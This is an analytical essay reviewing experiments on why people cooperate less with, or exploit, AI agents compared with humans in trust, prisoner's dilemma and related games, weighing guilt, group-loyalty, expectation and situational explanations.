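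Comparing the countries raises a harder problem for the guilt account. Japanese participants felt more guilt about exploiting an AI (2.5) than Americans felt about exploiting a human (1.5). Yet they repaid the AI less often (56%) than Americans repaid humans (75%), the opposite of what we would expect if the strength of guilt alone determined people's choices. Guilt may still explain differences within a country, but its average level does not predict differences in behavior between countries.

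Fear of betrayal can't explain the second player's choice, but other beliefs may still influence it. Karpus and colleagues propose that people repay cooperation when they see it as a sacrifice. A human who cooperates has presumably weighed her own interests against her partner's, but people may think that an AI merely does what its developers programmed or trained it to do, and so feel that they owe it nothing in return. On this view, low guilt results from a belief about why the AI cooperated.

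A lack of guilt also doesn't lead everyone to exploit machines. A third of the American second players gave up 60 cents to repay an AI. Some may have acted out of habit or misunderstood the game, and others may have wanted to look decent to the researchers.

Evidence from shopping supports a role for guilt, though it concerns what people say they would do. Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked people whether they would report an error at a shop's checkout. They were less willing to report it at an AI checkout or an ordinary self-checkout machine than with a human cashier. Lower guilt statistically accounted for the difference, and the researchers ruled out several other explanations, including empathy and the chance of being caught. People who considered the machine more humanlike were more willing to report the error.

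The checkout case is useful because the shop loses the same amount whether a cashier or a machine made the mistake. A customer who stays silent at a machine can't reasonably say that nobody is worse off. But she may think a cashier would get into trouble for the missing money, in which case speaking up would protect the cashier as well as the shop.

Guilt in dealings with AI also seems to depend on how the AI has behaved. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, found that people who had experienced discrimination by an algorithm were more prone to unethical behaviour as consumers. The researchers traced this partly to a drop in the guilt people expected to feel, which implies that people otherwise expect to feel some guilt in such dealings.

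A better test would change how much guilt people feel and then measure what they do. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues did this for generosity between humans in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*. They had 7,978 people play dictator games and varied what participants knew about the consequences of their decisions, because someone who does not know that a choice hurts another person has less reason to feel guilty about it. Researchers could use a similar method with AI agents by varying what participants know about who receives the machine's earnings.

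### Who loses when a machine loses?

One objection to the guilt account is that exploiting a machine hurts nobody, since software has no use for money. Karpus and colleagues themselves say that it may often be rational to have no qualms about exploiting a machine without feelings. In their original experiments, participants were told that their own points would be converted to money, but not what would happen to the AI's points.

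*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviews 160 earlier experiments with machine partners. In 132 of them, researchers told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. A person received the earnings in only nine. Much of the evidence that people treat machines worse than humans therefore comes from experiments in which participants could assume that nobody lost anything.

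Von Schenk and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions. Some played the dictator game. Others were second players in a game where their partner had already made a kind or unkind move. Each decision-maker made 30 choices between a more selfish and a more generous split, and the researchers paid out one at random. The partner was either a human or a machine, and the researchers varied what they said about who would receive the machine's earnings.

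| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Choices of the more generous split |
|---|---|
| Human, who keeps the money | 29.9% |
| Machine, another participant gets the money | 24.3% |
| Machine, its programmer gets the money | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information about the money | 14.5% |
| Machine, which "keeps" the money | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody gets the money | 9.4% |

When people weren't told what happened to the machine's earnings, they chose the generous split 15.5 percentage points less often for a machine than for a human. The gap shrank to 5.6 points when another participant received the machine's earnings and to 6.4 points when the programmer did. So when a person stood to lose, about 40% of the original gap remained, or about 30% of the gap found when nobody received the machine's earnings.

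Most of the gap in this experiment thus arose because there was no human who could lose money. The rest is harder to justify, because taking a pound from a machine that earns for a person costs that person a pound. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine in the middle makes the recipient seem more distant. Some participants may also have doubted that the other person would get the money.

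The paper's effect sizes are unreliable measures of these gaps. Von Schenk and colleagues report a *d* of 0.07 for the 5.6-point gap, which would imply a standard deviation of 80 points. Percentages run only from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation can't be much above 50.

The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave to their partner's earnings. If a participant is ahead of her partner and gives the partner's earnings a weight of β, her satisfaction is

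(1 − β) × her own earnings + β × her partner's earnings.

A participant who is ahead will give up at most β/(1 − β) pounds to raise her partner's earnings by one pound. The estimated β was 0.35 for a human partner, which gives a maximum of about 53 pence. For a machine whose earnings went to a person, β was about 0.25 and the maximum fell to just over 30 pence. For the other machines, β was close to zero, so participants would pay almost nothing.

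This pattern fits the guilt account, since people usually feel guilty when they are better off at someone else's expense. When participants were behind, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings, whether the partner was a human or a machine. We can learn little from that similarity, because they showed so little generosity towards humans that there was little to lose when the partner was a machine.

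Participants also seem to have believed whatever made selfishness easier. Among those who were told nothing about the machine's earnings, 41.9% said afterwards that nobody would get the money. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18.2% of them believed that nobody would get it. Among the players, 3.8% believed that the experimenter kept the money, compared with 21.4% of those who only read the instructions.

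Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that participants convinced themselves that no person was losing out. Different assistants classified the two groups' answers, which could have affected the comparison, but the differences are large. If the researchers are right, a lack of guilt towards machines is only part of the explanation. People who felt no guilt whoever lost the money would not need to convince themselves that no person did. People may feel guilty about the human behind the machine and avoid that feeling by assuming there isn't one.

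Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested whether people still exploit an AI agent that plays on behalf of a real person. Participants in the laboratory experiment played one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either humans or such agents, which behaved like humans. The researchers also recorded participants' beliefs and emotions.

Participants were as likely to cooperate with an agent as with a human in the one-shot games but less likely to in the repeated games, even though exploiting the agent cost a person money in both. By combining participants' choices with their beliefs, the researchers found that they more often defected on agents than on humans while expecting cooperation.

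The one-shot result differs from that of Karpus and colleagues, whose American participants cooperated less with an AI than with a human in the same type of game. The gap may be absent here because a person benefited from the agent's play, as the findings of von Schenk and colleagues would suggest, but the two studies also had different participants. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues tested only agents that represented a person, so their experiment can't show how people would have treated an agent that played for nobody.

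The repeated games are stronger evidence that exploitation does not depend entirely on the belief that nobody gets hurt. A study by Dvorak and colleagues, in which ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a real participant, also supports this conclusion. *Playing Against the Machine* lists the study among those in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI.

### Guilt and group loyalty

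Karpus and colleagues argue that their results don't fit the view that people treat AI as an out-group. They cite a meta-analysis in which people cooperated less with outsiders because they expected less cooperation from them. Their participants expected as much cooperation from AI agents as from humans, yet exploited the agents more.

This argument works against only one version of the in-group view. It does not apply to the favouritism in Tajfel's minimal group experiments, where the recipients made no choices. A second player who wants humans to do well would also repay a human more often than an AI, regardless of what she expected.

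The first player's choice in the trust game is a better test of the two accounts. If she cooperates, her partner ends up with 70 or 100 points instead of 30, so someone who favours humans should be more willing to risk cooperating with a human than with an AI. The guilt account predicts no difference, because a player who stops the game at once has not betrayed anybody. Americans cooperated with 78% of AI partners and 74% of humans, and Japanese participants with 79% and 68%. Neither country shows any sign of a preference for humans, though with about 100 people in each condition a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

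The guilt account also explains why Americans who exploited an AI felt less bad about it than those who exploited a human. Group loyalty could explain the same difference, but only if we also assume that people feel less guilt about harming outsiders.

In other experiments, both accounts predict the same result. Both predict that people will give less to a machine than to a human in the dictator game, either because they prefer to benefit a human or because they don't mind leaving a machine with nothing. Both also predict that people will give more when a person receives the machine's earnings, either because that person belongs to their group or because that person can suffer a loss. The findings of von Schenk and colleagues therefore don't favour either account.

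In a 2019 experiment by de Melo and Terada, people cooperated less with machines than with humans, but the gap closed when the machine had a face typical of the participant's own country. Group loyalty explains this better than guilt does. A familiar face does not make a program any more capable of being hurt, so it is not obvious why people would feel guiltier about exploiting it.

However, guilt may itself depend on group membership. Morell (2019), in *The short arm of guilt*, sorted people into groups in a laboratory and had them play a dictator game in which they could adjust their gift to what the recipient expected. Economists treat the wish not to disappoint such expectations as a form of guilt aversion. The recipient's expectations influenced gifts within a group more than gifts to the other group. If people feel less guilt towards outsiders in general, they may exploit AI agents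 without guilt because they see them as outsiders.

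## The view that people act on what they expect of the AI

On the expectation view, people treat humans and AI agents differently because they act on their beliefs about how able, fair and predictable an AI is. This can explain the gap without group loyalty or guilt. For example, a player in the stag hunt who expects an AI to take the safe option should take it too, whatever she feels about machines. Similarly, someone who thinks a program will misread her medical scan has a good reason to ask for a doctor.

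Behaviour based on correct beliefs about an AI is hard to call a bias. Mistaken beliefs do lead people to treat AI agents worse than humans who behave in the same way, but accurate information about how the AI behaves should correct them. That information would do much less to change someone who favours humans out of loyalty, or who feels no guilt towards machines.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

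The dispute about what people expect of algorithms began with forecasting. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than people did. Experts reacted with disbelief. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), researchers then assumed for decades that people distrusted algorithms before anyone tested this.

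In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this distrust and tested one possible cause. In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers. They used application details to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate 15 of the model's predictions were, some saw how accurate 15 of their own were, some saw both, and some saw neither. All then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

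The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The same pattern appeared in three more experiments, including one in which the alternative was another person's predictions. Most participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even these participants were reliably less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

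Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to a loss of confidence. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among participants who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants made larger mistakes than the model, but seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

But lower confidence does not explain the whole effect. Participants who had watched the model were about equally confident in the model and in the human, yet most still bet on the human. Participants also rated their confidence only after choosing, so some of the ratings may be justifications of the choice.

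Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers described the advice to some participants as the output of an algorithm and to others as the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply calculated the average. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

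weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.45. The average weight was also 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm, but 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when they predicted the popularity of songs and who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers predicted that people would rely more on human advice.

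The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which hurt their accuracy.

These two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human forecasts. Other researchers had cited those experiments as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. In tasks like these, people seem to start with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them sharply once they see it make a mistake.

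### Ability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, propose that people prefer an AI to a human only if the AI seems more capable at the task and personal treatment seems unnecessary. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans when at least one did not (*d* = −0.50).

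For example, a shop owner may need an accurate forecast of how many coats she will sell next winter. She may believe that an AI can draw on more sales records than any employee, and she does not need the forecaster to understand her as a person. Both conditions hold, so she should prefer the AI. People do prefer AI for forecasting product sales, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article about the research.

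Skin cancer diagnosis is an example of the opposite preference. A patient may accept that an AI recognises dangerous moles at least as well as a dermatologist. But she may also want someone to consider her own history and worries, and doubt that the AI will. The second condition then fails, so she should prefer the doctor.

A supplementary analysis by Qin and colleagues leaves out eight extreme effect sizes and gives separate results for each combination of the two conditions. The last column shows the range where the researchers expect the true effect in a new study to fall 80% of the time.

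| Is the AI seen as more capable? | Does the task need personal treatment? | Average effect size (*d*) | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |

The averages follow the predicted pattern, but the ranges are so wide that a new study could easily find that people prefer humans even when both conditions hold. Still, the two conditions predict people's preferences better than how analytical or emotional the task is. Qin and colleagues also had coders rate each task on those two qualities, and the ratings did not reliably identify the tasks for which people prefer AI.

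People do not reject AI in every task, but they may still prefer humans as such. Someone with a modest preference for humans could still choose an AI that is much better at the job.

It is also unclear whether the need for personal treatment depends on expectations. The patient may believe that an AI will overlook what is unusual about her case, and a good record with unusual cases might change her mind. Or she may simply want another human being to pay attention to her, however accurate the AI is. A patient of either kind would count as evidence for the theory, but only the first kind supports the expectation view.

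Qin and colleagues also did not measure participants' beliefs. Coders rated how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment each task needed. A preference for AI in tasks that coders considered suitable for it is indirect evidence that participants considered them suitable too.

### Has resistance to AI declined?

If people act on what they expect, they should become more willing to rely on AI as it improves. In *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. They found a modest average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). Responses to AI became less negative over time, especially in judgements of competence and performance, where the preference for humans has nearly disappeared in recent years. An article of the same title from Esade, Valenzuela's business school, says that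 resistance has fallen particularly since 2022, when the first widely used generative AI tools appeared.

The trend fits the expectation view well, because better AI should change judgements of competence the most. However, the old and new experiments did not follow the same people over time. Zehnle and colleagues also found that responses depend on what researchers call the AI, what it is used for and how realistic the experiment is. People responded more negatively to robots than to AI assistants or algorithms, and more negatively in transport and public safety than in business. If recent experiments involve fewer robots or more realistic tasks, part of the apparent change in attitudes may come from changes in what researchers study. Other researchers can test this, because Zehnle and colleagues have published their data and code and invite others to add new results.

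Even the finding about robots is uncertain. Qin and colleagues found that when people prefer AI, the preference is stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. The two teams analysed different sets of studies, and having a body may make people favour AI more in some tasks and less in others.

Familiarity with AI does not always reduce resistance either. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for humans in countries where more people use the internet. WRKdefined's *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI*, a podcast summary, describes a study that questioned more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months. Participants became less willing to hand tasks to AI, especially tasks that were personally meaningful, but their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. A podcast summary is weak evidence, but the study has the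 advantage of following the same people.

The decline is therefore plausible for judgements of how well AI performs. There is much less reason to believe it extends to personal tasks, and the consumer experiments do not show whether people have become more generous or cooperative towards AI agents.

### When ChatGPT decides for another person

Dvorak and colleagues studied cooperation and generosity in an online experiment with 3,552 people in the United Kingdom. Five games were played for money by 2,905 of them, and the rest tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from those of humans. In each pair of players, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the payoff.

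In some groups, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over. In others, the supported player could hand the decision to ChatGPT. The partners in these groups made two choices in every game, one in case the human decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In the remaining groups, the supported player could hand over the decision secretly, so the partner made a single choice without knowing who was deciding.

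The trust game differed from the one Karpus and colleagues used. The first player could send 2 units of money, which the researchers tripled, and the second player could return any part of the 6 units. The experiment also included a coordination game, in which both players picked one of five planets. Earth was the most popular choice. The players got 5 units each if they picked the same planet and 2 each if they did not.

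The following figures come from *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that lists all three kinds of partner side by side. The percentages in the final version differ by at most one point.

| Decision | Human decides | ChatGPT decides | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent money | 73% | 62% | 72% |
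| Trust game: returned, out of 6 units | 2.55 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 57% | 49% | 57% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| Coordination game: chose Earth | 69% | 60% | 70% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 | 4.69 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 | 4.11 |

People trusted ChatGPT less than humans, cooperated with it less and offered it less. They were also slightly less willing to accept a low offer from it. They behaved much the same whether the other player had chosen to use ChatGPT or had been assigned it by chance, so resentment of people who hand their decisions to an AI does not explain the gap. Participants who had used ChatGPT before did not react more favourably. Reactions also did not improve when the players ChatGPT supported answered seven questions about their personality so that it could imitate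 their preferences.

Dvorak and colleagues report that people had less faith in ChatGPT's kindness than in humans' (0.61 against 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the researchers calculated this "kindness index" from participants' choices in the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The index is therefore another measure of how much people cooperated, so it can't explain why they cooperated less with ChatGPT.

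The questionnaire after the games is better evidence because it measured beliefs separately. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the trustworthiness and cooperativeness of AI at 2.08 and that of humans at 2.25. They also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person (2.99 against 3.26). Relative to how much individuals varied, this difference was almost twice as large as the difference in expected cooperation (about 0.32 against 0.17). Lower expectations and weaker concern for equality could therefore both have contributed. However, participants may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had already done, as they may have with the confidence ratings in the forecasting experiments.

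The coordination game supports the expectation view most directly. Neither player can gain at the other's expense, so there is nothing to feel guilty about, and each does best by matching the other's choice. People who picked Earth less often with ChatGPT were presumably less sure what it would pick. They were right to be unsure, since ChatGPT rarely chose Earth.

In the stag hunt, people's caution was a mistake. Cooperating earned a player 8 units if the partner also cooperated and 1 if not, while defecting earned 5 or 4 respectively. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 1 + 7*p* on average and defecting earns 4 + *p*, so cooperating earns more whenever *p* is above one half. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30% of participants who defected against it would have got 5 units instead of 8.

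The 2024 version of the paper estimates that people's reactions to ChatGPT reduced average payoffs by about 6%, from 5.06 to 4.74 units. The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. The researchers calculated it by pairing up choices that people had made when their partner was ChatGPT, as if both players believed they were facing an AI. The calculation did not include ChatGPT's own choices.

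This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of people's reactions, but the 6% loss leaves out the effect of ChatGPT's own decisions. When Dvorak and colleagues included those decisions, average payoffs rose in most of the games. ChatGPT cooperated more than people did, made higher offers and accepted lower ones. Payoffs fell clearly in the coordination game, where ChatGPT's choices were hard to match.

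Payoffs did not fall overall when participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding. This is surprising because they expected other players to use ChatGPT often, and other players did, in 41% of decisions. If people had assumed that four in ten of their partners were using it, and had mixed how they behave toward humans and toward ChatGPT in that proportion, about 69% would have sent money in the trust game and 65% would have chosen Earth. In fact, 72% and 70% did, close to the figures for a human partner.

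Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are in doubt act as if they were dealing with a human. If so, people do not act on their expectations as carefully as the simplest version of the view assumes, since a substantial chance of facing an AI barely affected what they did. The study's design may also have contributed to this result. Participants who knew who was deciding made their choices for the human and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently, while those who did not know made only one choice.

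### Telling a mistaken expectation from weaker concern

People sometimes expect more of an AI than of a human. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. If everybody reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so too, everybody chooses zero. People who expect less of the others choose higher numbers.

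The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero and four expected the models to cooperate. Both models chose 50. Misjudging the models did not make the students lose, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

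The students always played against the models last, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they understood the game better by then. When the researchers left out the one session in which the comparable game against humans came first, the difference in average choices shrank from 6 points to 4 and could have been due to chance.

Mistaken expectations can also lower cooperation. In an older experiment, *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, people cooperated less with a computer than with a human in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Interviews suggested that some of them thought the computer responded at random, which would have given them no reason to cooperate. In fact, the computer copied their previous move in 80% of rounds, so it would usually have cooperated after they did.

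Such mistakes cannot explain the results of Karpus and colleagues, whose American participants expected an AI to cooperate and exploited it anyway. Among second players in the trust game who had predicted cooperation and received it, 80% repaid a human and only 35% repaid an AI. Dvorak and colleagues also found that second players returned less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, though the difference was much smaller (2.35 units against 2.55).

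Participants' expectations also differed between the two experiments. British participants playing first trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted humans, whereas the Americans in the study by Karpus and colleagues trusted an AI at least as much as humans. The Americans had read about an AI meant to respond much as people do, while the British participants were told they were playing with ChatGPT, which nearly half of them had used. People's expectations probably depend on which AI system researchers describe to them.

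If researchers record predictions and choices separately, they can estimate how much of a gap comes from each source. Let *p* be the share of people who expect their partner to cooperate, *a* the share of these people who cooperate themselves, and *b* the share who cooperate among those who expect defection. Then

overall cooperation = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

A lower *p* for AI partners means people expect less of them. A lower *a* means people treat an AI worse than a human even when they expect the same behaviour from both.

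In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% of the Americans expected a human partner to cooperate, and 71% of those cooperated themselves. Since 49% cooperated overall, *b* must have been about 17%:

0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.17 ≈ 0.49

With an AI partner, just over half of participants expected cooperation, and only 54% of those cooperated. Overall cooperation was 36%, which again implies that about 17% of those who expected defection cooperated. So people who expected defection cooperated at about the same rate with humans and AI agents.

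If people had kept their slightly lower expectations of the AI but otherwise treated it like a human, about 45% would have cooperated. Lower expectations therefore account for roughly 4 points of the 13-point gap, and even those 4 points could be due to chance. The other 9 points come from people who expected the AI to cooperate and defected anyway. The split could be very different for another AI or another country. In Japan, for example, there was no gap in this game.

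The method has its own weaknesses. It counts people as expecting cooperation whether they are 55% or 95% sure that their partner will cooperate. If people are less sure about AI agents than about humans, some of what looks like weaker concern for AI agents is doubt about whether they will cooperate. Karpus and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their predictions, and Japanese participants who expected an AI to cooperate were less confident than Americans who did. People may also predict whatever excuses the choice they want to make, much as the players studied by von Schenk and colleagues seemed to persuade themselves that nobody would receive the machine's money.

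Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing what people have reason to expect. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports repeated games in which participants played with a program that followed one of several fixed strategies. Whether they believed it was a bot or a human, they cooperated more with a program that always cooperated or copied their moves than with one that moved at random, and least with one that always defected. Experience of a partner's behaviour clearly matters. To test whether expectations about behaviour are the whole explanation, researchers could show people identical records of past cooperation for a human and an AI before a single game. If they are, people would treat the two alike.

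## The view that the gap depends on the situation

On the situational view, people apply the ordinary rules of social life, such as returning favours and keeping promises, to anything that behaves socially, and have no fixed tendency to treat machines worse than humans. These rules hardly applied in many of the experiments that found a gap, because participants read a few sentences about an AI, made one choice without communicating with it, and never dealt with it again. If they could talk to the AI or deal with it for longer, the gap should shrink or disappear.

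This view is about when the gap appears more than why. A lack of guilt or a mistaken expectation could still cause the gap in a silent, one-off game. But if a short conversation can remove it, it is misleading to say that people are biased against AI agents in general.

### Social rules applied to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people unconsciously follow social rules with computers, even while denying that a computer deserves such treatment. They called this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA. People tend to be kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does, and the group's best-known experiment tested whether people would be as tactful with a computer.

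A computer showed students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, although the comparison involved only 20 students.

In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. They also saw signs of retaliation. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed studies in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers. Nass and colleagues also predicted that people would treat computers as teammates. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which summarises this research, people did favour a computer on their own team.

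The politeness and reciprocity experiments compared one computer with another, so they suggest that people follow social rules with machines but don't show whether people follow them as strictly as they do with humans.

The politeness result has also failed to replicate. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students in the original 1990s experiment used computers mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that commented on its own performance was a novelty. She also considers that today's participants may have assumed the two machines were connected and been polite to both. A simpler possibility is that the original result was a fluke, since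 each group had only ten students.

If novelty is the explanation, politeness towards chatbots may fade too. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are new and behave more socially than desktop computers. But Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, cite research in which people became less polite as a conversation went on, and did so faster with an AI than with other people. This seems to conflict with the claim that longer contact improves how people treat machines.

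### Including an excluded bot

Newer evidence of social behaviour towards AI comes from a ball-tossing game called Cyberball. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, a review, reports that being left out of this game affects people the same way even when they know a computer controls the other players. Jianan Zhou and colleagues at Imperial College London studied the reverse case, where a person watches somebody leave out a bot. Brogan describes the experiment in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, published by the college.

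The 244 participants, aged 18 to 62, passed a virtual ball to a bot and another human. The other human threw the ball to the bot a fair number of times in some games and only to the participant in others. When the human excluded the bot, most participants threw to it more often, although they knew it was a bot. The effect was stronger among older people.

Earlier studies found that people compensate an excluded human in the same way, but this experiment did not include an excluded human for comparison. The throws also cost participants no money, whereas cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma does. And because participants could throw only to the bot or the rude player, some may have chosen the bot more to rebuke the human than to help the bot.

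### Repeated play without conversation

If people treat machines worse only because the encounter is brief, longer games should close the gap. The 2019 experiment in which people played against bots under true and false labels is a good test, because each game lasted at least 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 698 people for the experiment, which they reported in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

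People cooperated in 46% of rounds with actual bots and 41% with actual humans, counting both true and false labels. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. In the first round, the label made no reliable difference. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether it had just cooperated or defected. The gap lasted for the rest of the game.

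The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better when they treat the bot as a human, but this advice had almost no effect. Hiding the bot's identity did work, as it did when ChatGPT secretly made choices in Dvorak and colleagues' one-off games.

Prejudice alone does not explain the lasting gap, because the bots adapted to their partners. When people defected on a declared bot, it became less likely to seek mutual cooperation, which gave people more reason to defect. This feedback could have sustained a small initial difference for 50 rounds.

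Still, repetition alone does not seem to remove the gap. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people cooperated less with AI agents than with humans in repeated games but not in one-shot ones, which is the opposite of what the situational view predicts.

Conversation is a more promising remedy. *Playing Against the Machine* cites a 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which a version of S++ could send and understand simple ready-made messages. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the program. But the screen did not show participants whether their partner was human, and many could not tell. The experiment therefore shows that messages can increase cooperation with a machine, but it does not show whether they still do when people know their partner is a machine.

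### Conversation with a declared AI

Chowdhury Mohammad Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos tested this in *Playing Against the Machine*. Between March and June 2026, 234 participants at two British university laboratories each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with other participants or with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and they knew which. The chatbot started each game with no memory of earlier ones, and participants with human partners got a new partner for each game.

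In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, which gives an average of five rounds.

This changes which choice is in a player's self-interest. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points, while one who always defects can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. So even a player who cares nothing for an AI should cooperate if she thinks it will retaliate.

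The researchers compared four conditions. Some participants played with the AI without chatting, some chatted with it for up to three minutes before the first round of each game, and some chatted with it for up to two minutes before every round. A fourth group played with humans and could chat for 40 seconds before every round. The table shows how often the participants themselves cooperated.

| Partner and type of chat | All seven games | Last three games |
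|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 55% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | 80% |

One conversation at the start of a game raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. In a similar earlier experiment with human pairs, chatting before every round added about 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that human partners need further talks to repair broken agreements, whereas people playing with the AI had little to repair. The AI cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games, and rarely defected first.

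With chat before every round, people cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with a human. This difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large machine penalty when people can chat, but a small penalty remains possible in the later games.

The human and AI partners differed in more than their label, however. GPT-5.2 cooperated more reliably than people do, and its messages were longer and more strategic. People may have penalised it for being a machine but rewarded it even more for being dependable, much as the bots' skill hid the effect of their label in the 2019 experiment. The groups also played in different laboratories, the human pairs in Birmingham and the people who chatted with the AI in Lancaster, though the two laboratories recruit similar students.

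#### How people played

People did not just cooperate at different rates. The researchers estimated which simple strategies best matched participants' choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. They considered six, including these four:

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 40% | 15% |
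| Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | 9% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect | 40% | 12% | 28% |

The researchers conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. If so, people who chat with an AI are more lenient towards it than towards a human, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were generally biased against machines.

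But the last three strategies in the table produce the same moves until somebody defects. In the games with an AI and chat before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, compared with 29% in the games with humans. The difference in unconditional cooperation, 40% against 15%, could be due to chance (*p* = 0.062). More than half of the participants who chatted with the AI before every round still played in a way that best matched strategies that respond to a partner's defection. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the estimates describe how people played, not what they would have done if the AI had defected.

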